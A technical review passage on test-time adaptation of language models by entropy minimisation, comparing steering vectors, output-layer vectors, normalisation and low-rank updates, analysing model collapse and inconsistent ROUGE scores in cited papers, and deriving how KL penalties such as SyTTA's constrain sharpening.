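Before the first layer, a language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen, 2026) places 20 extra vectors of the same size, called Test-Time Steering Vectors, in front of the prompt's embeddings and leaves all the weights fixed. The model writes answers to a batch of unlabelled questions, and the method adjusts the extra vectors to lower the average entropy of the generated tokens.

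The vectors influence the whole computation because later positions attend to them. For a single added vector, and ignoring the effect of token positions, Kang and colleagues write the output of the first attention layer at position $i$ as

$$t_i' = (1 - \alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\, b$$

where $t_i$ is the original output, $\alpha_i$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to the vector, and $b$ is a direction that depends only on the vector. Every position therefore moves towards the same direction, but by different amounts. In their experiments, the shift grew in later layers.

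Training the vectors took 20 passes over each test set in batches of 16, or about 640 updates for the 500 problems of MATH-500. The same vectors were then used for every question. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 20 vectors contain about 72,000 numbers and add only 20 positions to each prompt.

Finding the vectors takes more computation than adjusting the output scores, because the gradient has to travel back through every layer to reach them. Training vectors instead of weights mainly saves memory. The AdamW optimiser keeps two running averages for every number it trains, which for 7 billion weights would take 56 gigabytes at 32-bit precision.

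On four maths benchmarks, the vectors raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 17.2 points, compared with 14.1 points from entropy minimisation on all the weights. Llama-3.1-8B again gained little. Its average rose only from 26.1% to 26.6%, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 50.6% to 49.4%.

Most of the gain depended on having many questions to learn from. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Kang and colleagues also tried optimising separate vectors for each question:

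| Vectors | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 39.4% | 27.3% |
| Separate for each question | 10.0% | 43.4% | 27.8% |
| One set for the whole test | 6.7% | 68.4% | 29.8% |

A service that answers questions as they arrive could get the larger gain only by first collecting a set of similar questions.

The vectors also transferred between tests. Those optimised on MATH-500 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 42.5% to 62.5% on AMC problems, close to the 65.0% reached with vectors optimised on AMC itself. On Minerva, the model scored 26.5% with the MATH-500 vectors and 22.8% with vectors optimised on Minerva. This suggests that the vectors have a general effect, such as getting the model to write out its solution or box its answer. A fixed set of vectors in front of every question is in effect a prompt, and Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen's scores depend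 strongly on the prompt. A well-written prompt would therefore be a more informative baseline than the two adaptation methods that Kang and colleagues chose.

Their result for Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, needs similar caution. The vectors raised its MATH-500 score from 51.8% to 60.2%. But the model scored 56.7% without them on AIME 2024, a much harder test, so something other than ability probably lowered its original MATH-500 score. The cause may be the limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. If so, the vectors may have helped by making answers shorter.

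On MATH-500, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose and then levelled off over the 20 passes, without the late decline that often occurs when entropy minimisation changes the weights. Kang and colleagues attribute this to keeping the weights fixed, but their learning rate also fell to a hundredth of its starting value by the end, so the updates may have become too small to cause a decline.

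Because the weights stay fixed, removing the vectors restores the original model exactly, but the vectors can still harm answers written while they are in place. A single vector helped substantially, and results were best with 20 vectors and worse with 40.

### A vector before the output layer

*SLOT* (2025) adds a single vector to the final internal representation, from which the model computes its logits. It adjusts the vector with three gradient steps to make the user's prompt more likely, generates an answer with the vector in place, and then discards the vector. Because its loss is not entropy, its results help to compare places to intervene but aren't evidence for entropy minimisation.

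A trainable vector takes the least compute to optimise when it is added to the network's final representations. The program runs the network over the prompt once and stores these representations, so each gradient step involves only the output layer. Five steps added 7.9% to the running time on grade-school maths problems. One step was slightly faster than none, so the timings are only accurate to within a few per cent.

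Qwen2.5-7B improved from 57.5% to 66.2% on these problems, but it also followed the required answer format more often, which may explain part of the gain. On a set of Chinese exams, an older Qwen model gained 8.6 points on the hard questions and lost 1.2 points in the humanities.

With *SLOT*'s adaptation, a small reasoning model solved between 7 and 12 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, depending on the learning rate and number of steps. The unadapted model solved 8. *SLOT* reports this as evidence that the settings hardly matter. But its standard setting led to 8 right answers in this comparison and 9 in the main results, so much of the variation may be noise.

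Kang and colleagues conclude that steering from the input works better, because their vectors raised accuracy far more than *SLOT*'s did. But the two methods use different losses, and their vectors were learned from the whole test set, while *SLOT* learns from one prompt at a time. The gains they list for *SLOT* also match those in its own paper, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 57.6% on MATH-500, compared with 51.0% in theirs. The fairest comparison is with their separate vectors for each question, which had a 4-point advantage on MATH-500.

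A weakness of adding a vector here is that it shifts each token's logit by the same amount at every position in the answer. In *SLOT*, the end-of-text token's logit fell the most, probably because that token doesn't occur within a prompt, so making the prompt more likely pushes it down. *SLOT* presents the longer reasoning that results as a benefit, but a model that takes longer to stop also has more time to fall into repetition.

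*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that steering the internal representations too strongly distorts the output distribution and degrades the text, even though the weights never change. The danger would probably be greater with an entropy loss, because a large enough vector can rank the same token first at every position, which is the trivial minimum of that loss.

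### Normalisation parameters

The smallest weight change in common use adjusts only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, as in Tent. Image classifiers often normalise with statistics from a whole batch, and 200 images is a common batch size on the small corrupted-image benchmarks. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls this reliance on batch size unrealistic for a model in use. Language models usually normalise each token's signals separately, so they can adapt to a single input.

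Huang and colleagues changed these parameters throughout Whisper, in both the part that processes the audio and the part that writes the text. In the version they used most, these make up about 33,000 of the model's 74 million parameters. Changing them was enough to cut the word error rate on noisy speech.

A scale parameter can only strengthen or weaken an existing signal, and a shift parameter can only add a constant to it. This limits what an update can learn, but the update may still do as much harm, because weakening the wrong signal affects every token. The gradient must still pass through the whole network.

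### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, can combine signals in new ways without training a whole weight matrix. It leaves the original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 4, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, so together they contain 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% as many as $W$. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Discarding $A$ and $B$ undoes every update, and a service can keep a separate adapter for each user.

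Xu and colleagues use rank-4 adapters in the attention layers and start with new ones for every prompt. Like *SLOT*, they raise the likelihood of the prompt instead of lowering entropy. Their analysis explains why the size of the step matters so much. If $g_x$ is the gradient of the prompt's log-probability and $g_y$ that of the correct answer, a step of size $\eta$ changes the answer's log-probability by

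$$\eta\,\langle g_x, g_y\rangle + O(\eta^2)$$

The first term is positive when changes that make the prompt more likely also make the answer more likely. The remainder grows roughly with the square of the step size, so a large step can do harm even in a direction where small steps help. The same reasoning applies to an entropy loss if the direction of falling entropy replaces $g_x$.

### Over-updating

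Xu and colleagues show how quickly this can go wrong. They adapted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to prompts from a mixed collection of specialist questions, instructions and reasoning problems, and measured the average negative log-probability of each token in the correct answer. They compared a fixed learning rate with two kinds of learned rate, one that changes only from step to step and one that also differs between layers:

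| Steps | Fixed rate | Learned for each step | Learned for each step and layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.17 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 5.85 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 11.50 | 2.27 | 1.70 |

At the fixed rate, the first step did no apparent harm, but the second ruined the model. A model that gave all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens equal probability would score 11.76, so after five steps the adapted model was hardly better than guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.233 to 0.003.

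On the same collection, the fixed-rate method barely changed Qwen3-32B, with the measure going from 2.18 to 2.17 after five steps. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore destroy another. A pilot test should run for at least as many steps as the deployed system will take.

Xu and colleagues train a small second network to set the learned rates. It takes a summary of the prompt and outputs a multiplier for each layer at each step, with separate values for two of the layer's attention matrices. The best multipliers differed by orders of magnitude between neighbouring layers. On average, they were largest at the first step, which produced most of the improvement, and then dropped quickly.

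Adaptation at inference time needs no labels, but training the second network takes about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each combination of model and dataset. The learned rates also don't always help. On short factual questions, the overlap score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers fell from 0.277 before adaptation to 0.251 after five steps at the learned rates, and to 0.029 at the fixed rate. Someone without labels could still copy the general pattern of one larger step followed by much smaller ones, although Xu and colleagues tested it only with prompt likelihood.

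### Comparing the options

Greedy decoding and a lower temperature are the natural starting points, since they need almost no extra computation and leave the model unchanged. An option that changes more is worth its risks only if it beats them in the pilot test. Updating all the weights is the hardest to justify. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it improved results less than adding 20 vectors did, and undoing it requires a full copy of the original weights, about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision.

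| What changes | What the program stores | Main cost | What a bad update can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Nothing after each token | A few steps on the logits, or a search for a temperature, at every token | The current answer |
| One vector before the output layer | One vector per prompt | A few passes through the output layer | The current answer, including when it stops |
| Vectors in front of the prompt | About 20 vectors per task | Hundreds of updates through the whole network | Every answer that uses the vectors |
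| Normalisation scales and shifts | Well under 1% of the weights | Gradients through the whole network | The current answer with a reset, all later answers without one |
| Low-rank adapters | Two thin matrices for each adapted matrix | Gradients through the whole network | The same, with more ways for the model to change |
| All weights | A full copy of the original | Gradients and optimiser memory for every weight | Every later answer for every user of that copy, until someone restores the original |

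## What entropy alone did to language models adapted on new domains

The most direct evidence that entropy minimisation makes language models collapse comes from two papers that trained low-rank adapters. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a paper by Xu, Yao and colleagues both applied entropy methods from image classification to specialist questions, and some models then scored near zero. However, the scores only measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and the tables in the paper by Xu, Yao and colleagues contradict each other.

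### Questions and update settings

Hu and colleagues built the AdaptEval benchmark from ten public datasets, taking 5,000 examples from each. Three datasets test instruction following and three test maths or logic. The other four cover geography (mostly earth science), agriculture, medicine and finance. The medical examples are conversations between patients and doctors, generated by ChatGPT. The finance set includes general requests, such as one for a Halloween outfit.

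Hu and colleagues applied Tent to a language model by having it write 80 tokens in reply to each question and lowering the entropy of its predictions for those tokens. They describe no policy-gradient term, so they presumably used teacher forcing. They trained rank-8 adapters in the attention layers, one question at a time, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. They adapted the model on all 5,000 questions in a dataset, without the answers, and then had it answer them with greedy decoding. They also tested EATA, which learns only from selected low-entropy outputs, and COME, which uses a more conservative loss.

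Xu, Yao and colleagues used the domain and instruction datasets to test their method, which adds other terms to the entropy loss. For comparison, they ran Tent and EATA, following Hu and colleagues' versions. They also used rank-8 adapters, but their learning rate was $10^{-5}$, a fifth of the rate Hu and colleagues used. They restored the original model before each new domain, so any collapse happened within a single dataset.

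### What the score measures

Both papers mainly report ROUGE-Lsum. For each sentence of the reference answer, it looks for words that the model's answer contains in the same order, allowing gaps. It then combines precision $P$, the matched share of the model's answer, with recall $R$, the matched share of the reference:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This penalises answers that are much longer than the reference. One question in AdaptEval, which asks why cassava grown from stem cuttings matures faster than cassava grown from seed, has a 21-word reference answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, a 300-word answer that matches all 21 words scores 13, while a 40-word answer that matches only 12 of them scores 39. This penalty is probably why unadapted models score only around 8 to 11 on agriculture in both papers. Xu, Chen and Yin also warn that the score depends heavily on wording and style.

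### Llama falls and Qwen rises

The main table by Xu, Yao and colleagues shows opposite results for two instruction-tuned models:

| Domain | Llama-3.2-3B, unadapted | Llama-3.2-3B, Tent | Qwen2.5-7B, unadapted | Qwen2.5-7B, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8.34 | 0.98 | 9.43 | 19.64 |
| Geography | 22.02 | 4.59 | 22.03 | 22.15 |
| Medicine | 14.13 | 9.32 | 12.51 | 5.31 |
| Finance | 21.45 | 2.33 | 23.88 | 28.59 |
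| Average | 16.48 | 4.30 | 16.96 | 18.92 |

Larger models from the same families followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 16.51 to 4.73, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose slightly from 18.23 to 18.97. On the instruction datasets, both families scored lower, but Llama fell much further. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 30.23 to 5.93, and Qwen2.5-7B from 31.00 to 24.26.

### Scores that do not fit together

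The appendix to the same paper lists other scores for the same combinations of model, method and dataset. ROUGE-1 counts shared words in any order. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that appear in the same order across the whole text, while ROUGE-Lsum requires the same order only within a sentence. If all three scores come from the same answers, ROUGE-Lsum should lie between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, apart from rare exceptions caused by how the program breaks ties.

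On agriculture, the unadapted Llama-3.2-3B has a ROUGE-L of 6.63, a ROUGE-Lsum of 8.34 and a ROUGE-1 of 9.09. With Tent, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 are almost unchanged at 6.64 and 9.02, but ROUGE-Lsum falls to 0.98.

This is not an isolated slip. The paper covers four models and seven datasets, which makes 28 scores per method. All 28 ROUGE-Lsum scores for the unadapted models lie in the expected range, but 22 of the 28 for Tent are below the matching ROUGE-L. The choice of metric therefore decides whether there was a collapse at all. The average domain scores before and after Tent were:

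| Model | ROUGE-Lsum | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.48 → 4.30 | 12.34 → 11.04 | 18.24 → 16.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.51 → 4.73 | 12.33 → 14.94 | 18.24 → 20.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.96 → 18.92 | 12.35 → 18.96 | 18.56 → 25.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18.23 → 18.97 | 13.28 → 17.68 | 20.09 → 24.78 |

Tent slightly lowered the smallest model's ROUGE-L score and raised the scores of the other three. Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-L score on medicine rose from 8.56 to 10.70, although another metric showed a loss. On agriculture, Qwen2.5-7B improved by every metric.

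A stricter scoring program for the main table could explain the ROUGE-Lsum scores that are too low, but not the ones that are too high. For EATA on Llama-3.1-8B and finance, ROUGE-Lsum is 14.60 while ROUGE-1 is only 13.89, and a few scores for the paper's own method are too high in the same way. Most likely, some scores in the main table and the appendix come from different runs. The paper doesn't show which set is right, so its near-zero scores are weak evidence of collapse.

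### The earlier results

Hu and colleagues provide better evidence. Of their 28 ROUGE-Lsum scores for Tent, 25 lie between ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, and the other three miss the range by less than two points. Their tables aren't flawless either, since three of the less important scores for one model are identical for medicine and finance. Averaged over the four domains, their ROUGE-Lsum scores were:

| Model | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | COME |
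|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | 11.6 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.8 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 14.3 |

All three methods lowered the average score for every model. With Tent, Llama-3-8B got worse on all seven domain and instruction datasets, and its score on agriculture fell from 8.34 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B was again the least affected, but this time it got worse on every dataset except agriculture, where its score rose from 9.81 to 11.80.

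Both papers tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, but none of the Tent or EATA scores for these models match, so Xu, Yao and colleagues didn't copy the earlier results. Some differences are large. On finance, Tent lowered Qwen's score from 27.39 to 16.48 in the earlier paper but raised it from 23.88 to 28.59 in the later one. Even without adaptation, Qwen scored 44.39 on one instruction dataset in the earlier paper and 38.17 in the later one, so the learning rate wasn't the only difference between the experiments.

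Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models*, ran the same methods on the same four domains with Llama-3.1-8B. Tent barely changed the average score, which was 17.24 compared with 17.31 for the unadapted model. EATA averaged 16.81, and COME averaged 12.81, mainly because its finance score fell from 22.51 to 6.99. On grade-school maths problems, though, Tent lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 70.2%.

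Their model answered each question as it arrived, so its early answers came from a model that had hardly changed, and these can hide a collapse that comes late in the stream. A model tested this way can still collapse early. Hu and colleagues also ran Tent on a stream of questions, updating Llama-3-8B after every 100, and its average score on agriculture was only 1.12, compared with 8.34 without adaptation. If the model had answered as well as before for more than about 13% of the stream, those answers alone would have pushed the average above 1.12, so the damage must have begun within roughly the first 670 of the 5,000 questions. Both papers had the model answer questions during adaptation but got very different results, so something else must matter, such as the size of the updates.

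### Were the updates just too large?

For the maths and logic datasets, Hu and colleagues list a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, one-fiftieth of the rate for the domain datasets. Tent did little harm to most models on these tasks. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell only from 76.1% to 75.8% on grade-school maths. But Tent reduced Llama-2-13B from 25.0% to 0.4% on another maths dataset, and EATA reduced Llama-3.2-3B from 77.6% to 0.3% on grade-school maths. A low learning rate therefore helps at best some of the time, and the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed as well as the rate.

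Another comparison suggests that the size of the updates isn't the whole problem. Hu and colleagues' own method trains the model to assign a higher probability to the user's question, rather than to be more confident in its reply. With the same kind of adapter, and apparently the same learning rate, it raised Llama-3-8B's domain average from 17.2 to 25.4, while Tent lowered it to 3.3. The two methods differ in both the loss and the text the model learns from, so either could explain the difference in results.

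### Did the models repeat themselves?

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xu, Yao and colleagues measure repetition or print any answers from a model adapted with Tent or EATA. A near-zero ROUGE score shows that something is badly wrong with the answers, but the model could be looping, giving empty answers, writing in another language or giving the same irrelevant reply to every question.

Even a good answer can score low if the model goes on to repeat itself. Suppose the 40-word answer about cassava falls into a loop and grows to 500 words. It still contains the same 12 words from the reference, but its score drops from 39 to 5. Separate precision and recall figures would show this, but both papers report only combined scores.

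In the detailed tables by Hu and colleagues, Llama-2-13B with Tent on finance scores exactly 0.49 on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-Lsum, and zero on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. A long one-word loop would produce this pattern. If an answer consisted of the word "the" 500 times, and the 20-word reference contained "the" twice, the first three scores would all be 0.77 and ROUGE-2 would be zero. But any long text that shared only a word or two with the reference could also produce it.

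On one instruction dataset, Qwen2.5-7B adapted with EATA scored exactly zero on every measure of word overlap and on BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare meanings. Even the other failed models had a BERTScore above 40 out of 100, so this one probably wrote nothing, unless the scoring itself failed.

Agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, have stopped too early after entropy minimisation. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that operates websites, in three runs on each of two sets of tasks. On VisualWebArena, the unadapted model completed 61 tasks over three rounds, while the adapted one completed 23, 36 and 34 in the three runs. More and more attempts ended after a single step. In the third round, there were 33 such attempts without adaptation and between 76 and 117 with it.

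On the other set, WebArena, the adapted model completed 66, 58 and 70 tasks, compared with 65 without adaptation. Entropy fell from about 0.11 to 0.015 on both sets, so the drop did not distinguish failed runs from the others.

### Why might Llama and Qwen differ?

The agent results show that Qwen models can also collapse and that the task matters. In both AdaptEval papers, though, Tent did less harm to Qwen than to most Llama models. There are several hypotheses about why.

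Xu, Yao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training after the initial stage may have made it more stable, which would explain why some of their own method's safeguards made less difference for Qwen. They also say that larger Qwen models have lower-entropy outputs, which would leave less entropy for Tent to remove. But they offer these ideas to explain their own method's results and did not test them on Tent.

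The same learning rate may also change Llama more than Qwen. In an experiment by Xu, Chen and Yin, which also used prompts from AdaptEval, a fixed learning rate ruined Llama-3.3-70B within five steps but barely changed Qwen3-32B. Their loss did not include entropy, so the difference between Llama and Qwen may not be specific to entropy minimisation.

Qwen's gains on agriculture might come from shorter answers, which are closer in length to the references. This would explain why the score rose, but not why the model avoided collapse. Chance may also have contributed to the gains. The three agent runs on VisualWebArena completed between 23 and 36 tasks with the same settings, and neither AdaptEval paper reports how much Tent's scores vary between runs.

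An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by adapting Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to the same questions with the same entropy loss, using several learning rates and at least three runs for each. After every 100 questions, both models would answer a fixed set of other questions. The researchers would record the answers' correctness and length, any loops or empty answers, and each model's KL divergence from its unmodified version.

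| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Llama moves further at the same learning rate | Both models fail at about the same divergence, but Llama reaches it sooner |
| Later training makes Qwen more stable | Qwen tolerates a larger divergence, and this advantage shrinks when the experiment uses the base versions of both models |
| Shorter answers raise Qwen's score | Asking the unmodified Qwen model for answers of the same length gives a similar gain |
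| Chance | The difference between the families is no larger than the difference between runs |

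## Keeping the adapted model close to the original

One safeguard against collapse is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually a KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the adapted model's next-token distribution diverges from that of the reference model, the unmodified original. Its effect depends on its weight and on the direction of the KL divergence. The best-known weights for language models are too small to rule out collapse on their own.

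### Two ways to measure the divergence

Call the reference model's distribution at one position $q$ and the adapted model's distribution $p$. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two possible penalties:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\quad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Reverse KL is large if the adapted model gives high probability to a token that has almost none under the reference model, whereas forward KL is large if the adapted model gives almost no probability to a token that is reasonably likely under the reference model.

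Suppose $q$ is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the adapted model puts all its probability on the first token. Reverse KL is then log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats, while forward KL is infinite. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that concentrating on one component of a mixture gives a reverse KL of minus the logarithm of that component's weight, and that dropping all the others adds nothing.

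### Reverse KL and entropy

Treat each next-token distribution as free to change without affecting any other. Reverse KL equals $-H(p) - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$, so adding it to the entropy with weight $\lambda$ gives

$$H(p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = (1-\lambda)\,H(p) - \lambda \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The penalty contains the entropy with a minus sign, and the outcome depends on how much of the original entropy term it cancels.

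If $\lambda$ is below 1, some of the entropy term is left. Entropy is concave and the other sum is linear, so the objective is lowest when all the probability is on one token. If that is token $i$, the objective equals $-\lambda \log q_i$, which is lowest for the reference model's top token. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the entropy cancels, and the remaining linear sum is also lowest when all the probability is on the top token.

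If $\lambda$ is above 1, the loss equals, up to a constant,

$$(\lambda-1)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z}\,q^{\lambda/(\lambda-1)}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is therefore $p_i \propto q_i^{\lambda/(\lambda-1)}$. With $\lambda = 2$ the exponent is 2. Squaring (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11).

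A temperature also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, so at its minimum this loss reproduces the reference model at a temperature of $1 - 1/\lambda$, here 0.5. Setting that temperature directly gives the same result without changing the weights. Adapting the weights can do more only because the positions share parameters.

### Forward KL and entropy

The original model's softmax gives every token some probability, so the forward KL divergence, KL(original‖adapted), is infinite if the adapted model puts all its probability on one token. Adding this divergence to the loss with any positive weight rules out that solution, but the minimum can still be very close to it.

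To find the minimum, set the gradient to zero. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the gradient of forward KL with respect to the logits as the difference between the two distributions, $p - q$ in the notation here. Together with the entropy gradient, this requires

$$p_k(\log p_k + H) = \lambda\,(p_k - q_k)$$

for every token $k$. Solving it numerically for $q$ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives:

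| Weight $\lambda$ | Minimum with reverse KL | Minimum with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9994, 0.0004, 0.0002) |
| 0.16 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.983, 0.010, 0.006) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.82, 0.12, 0.06) |
| 2 | (0.66, 0.24, 0.11) | (0.64, 0.23, 0.13) |

At a weight of 2, forward and reverse KL give nearly the same result. At 0.16, forward KL only technically avoids the one-token solution. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning. With a forward penalty, the model's other strategies always keep some probability, but as the penalty's weight decreases, that probability falls at least proportionally.

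### How strongly the penalty pulls

The minimum matters less if adaptation stops long before reaching it, so the size of the penalty's gradient along the way also matters. At the start, $p$ equals $q$ and the gradient of either penalty is zero, so the first step only minimises entropy, whatever the penalty's weight.

The gradient of a reverse KL penalty has a simple form as long as the adapted distribution $p$ is the reference distribution $q$ at a lower temperature $T$. Then $\log(p_k/q_k)$ equals $(1-T)\log p_k$ plus a constant, and a penalty of weight $\lambda$ has gradient $\lambda(1-T)\,p_k(\log p_k + H)$. This is the entropy gradient with the opposite sign, multiplied by $\lambda(1-T)$. A penalty of weight 0.16 therefore cancels 8% of the entropy gradient at a temperature of 0.5, and always less than 16%.

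A small reverse penalty can be more effective against another kind of collapse, in which shared parameters make the same token the most likely one at every position. Suppose the reference model gives "the" a probability of one in a million at some position. With a weight of 0.16, making "the" certain there adds a penalty of 0.16 × 13.8, or 2.2 nats, which is more than the 1.03 nats of entropy it would remove from a distribution like the one above. The penalty equals the entropy removed when the reference probability is about 0.0016. With a weight of 0.01, that probability falls to around $10^{-45}$, so the penalty gives almost no protection.

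Loops are harder to penalise because the reference model also becomes confident once a text has started repeating. If the reference model gives odds of 81 to 1 that the loop will continue, an adapted model that is certain to continue it incurs a penalty of only 0.012 nats per step, even with a penalty weight of 1.

### SyTTA

Xu, Yao and colleagues combine a reverse KL penalty with entropy minimisation in SyTTA, short for Synergistic Test-time Adaptation. For each question in a batch, the program

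1. computes an input loss, the average negative log-probability of the question's own tokens,
2. obtains a prefix, the first 4 to 16 tokens of an answer,
3. computes an output loss, the sum of the entropies along the prefix plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the reverse KL divergences from the reference model,
4. weights the two losses, adds them and updates a rank-8 adapter.

After one pass over all the questions from a domain, the program freezes the weights and answers the same questions.

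SyTTA has two modes. In Static-Ref, the unmodified model writes every prefix in advance, and the program stores the prefixes with their logits. In Dynamic-Ref, the model being adapted writes a new prefix for each update. Despite the names, the reference distribution comes from the unmodified model in both modes, and Dynamic-Ref changes only the prefixes.

During adaptation, the static mode needs one forward pass per question, while the dynamic mode needs $k+1$ for a prefix of $k$ tokens. This count excludes the work of producing the stored prefixes. Storing the logits for 5,000 questions, with four positions each and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, also takes about 5 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

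The KL weight is 0.16 for both Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.01 for Qwen2.5-14B. Xu, Yao and colleagues chose the smaller value for Qwen2.5-14B because its outputs have lower entropy, so they considered a weight of 0.16 too restrictive. Both values are far below 1, so if the output distribution could be chosen freely, the output loss would still be lowest with all probability on the reference model's top token.

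### What the printed algorithm does

The formula for the output loss already includes the KL term, but the algorithm adds it a second time when it combines the losses. If $w$ is the weight of the output loss, the KL weight relative to entropy becomes $\lambda(1 + 1/w)$. For $w = 1$, the KL weight doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

The weight $w$ comes from a balancing rule meant to keep the input and output losses on a comparable scale. As printed, the rule instead widens any gap between them, because it gives each loss a weight proportional to its own size. For example, an input loss of 3 and an output loss of 6 get weights of 0.67 and 1.33, so they contribute 2 and 8, and the ratio between them grows from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The rule clips the ratio of the weights only when it is below 0.001 or above 1,000. For stability, it also divides both losses by a moving average of their total, but this average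 cancels out when the rule normalises the weights.

Elsewhere the paper describes the rule as directing effort to the dominant source of uncertainty, which does match the formula. The rule also usefully reduces the weight of the output loss as entropy falls, which weakens the pressure to sharpen. If the experiments also added the KL term twice, the relative KL weight would pass 1 once the output loss fell below about a tenth of the input loss, and the KL term would then be strong enough to stop a free distribution from collapsing. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the output loss would have to fall below one two-hundredth of the input loss.

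### The case for reverse KL

Xu, Yao and colleagues argue that forward KL allows the model to spread probability over many tokens, which raises entropy and makes updates less stable. They say reverse KL protects better against repetition and tokens to which the reference model gives very low probability.

The derivation supports only the part of the claim about improbable tokens. A repeated phrase is often highly probable under the reference model too, and only forward KL excludes a one-token solution. The ablation doesn't show which direction works better, because it compares reverse KL only with using no penalty.

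*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL in reinforcement learning on maths problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and reverse KL worked better. The paper's likely explanation is that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for maths. This gives some support for choosing reverse KL, but a penalty that keeps entropy high is less of a concern in a method that already pushes it down.

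The direction of the KL divergence may hardly matter for small updates. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, study distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. When the two models are close, forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order. Their effects differ only when the models are further apart. Forward KL then leaves the imitating model with more entropy than its teacher, and reverse KL usually leaves it with less.

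### Results and ablations

With a four-token prefix in static mode, SyTTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average ROUGE-Lsum over the four AdaptEval domains from 16.96 to 27.00. Some ROUGE-Lsum scores in this paper conflict with its other metrics, but these are consistent with the rises in ROUGE-L from 12.35 to 22.47 and ROUGE-1 from 18.56 to 29.89. The other three models gained between 7.6 and 8.9 points in the same configuration.

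Much of this gain probably comes from the input loss. The method by Hu and colleagues, which learns only from the question's text, scored 23.81 on Qwen2.5-7B in the same table. On Llama-3.1-8B it scored 24.96, compared with 25.08 for SyTTA. Shorter answers could also explain part of the gain, since the score penalises length.

Averaging over all seven datasets and both modes shows the effect of prefix length:

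| Prefix | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 22.4 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 24.1 |
| 2 tokens | 28.6 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| 4 tokens | 29.1 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| 8 tokens | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
| 16 tokens | 28.0 | 29.4 | 31.2 | 31.4 |

Four tokens is a reasonable default prefix length, but the differences are small. According to the paper's text, 4 tokens beat 16 by about six points for Llama-3.2-3B and one for Qwen2.5-7B, but the gaps in its own tables are 1.2 and 0.3. In the text, the static mode also leads by about five points on Llama-3.1-8B, but in the tables the dynamic mode is ahead at every prefix length, by 0.8 points on average over 4 and 16 tokens.

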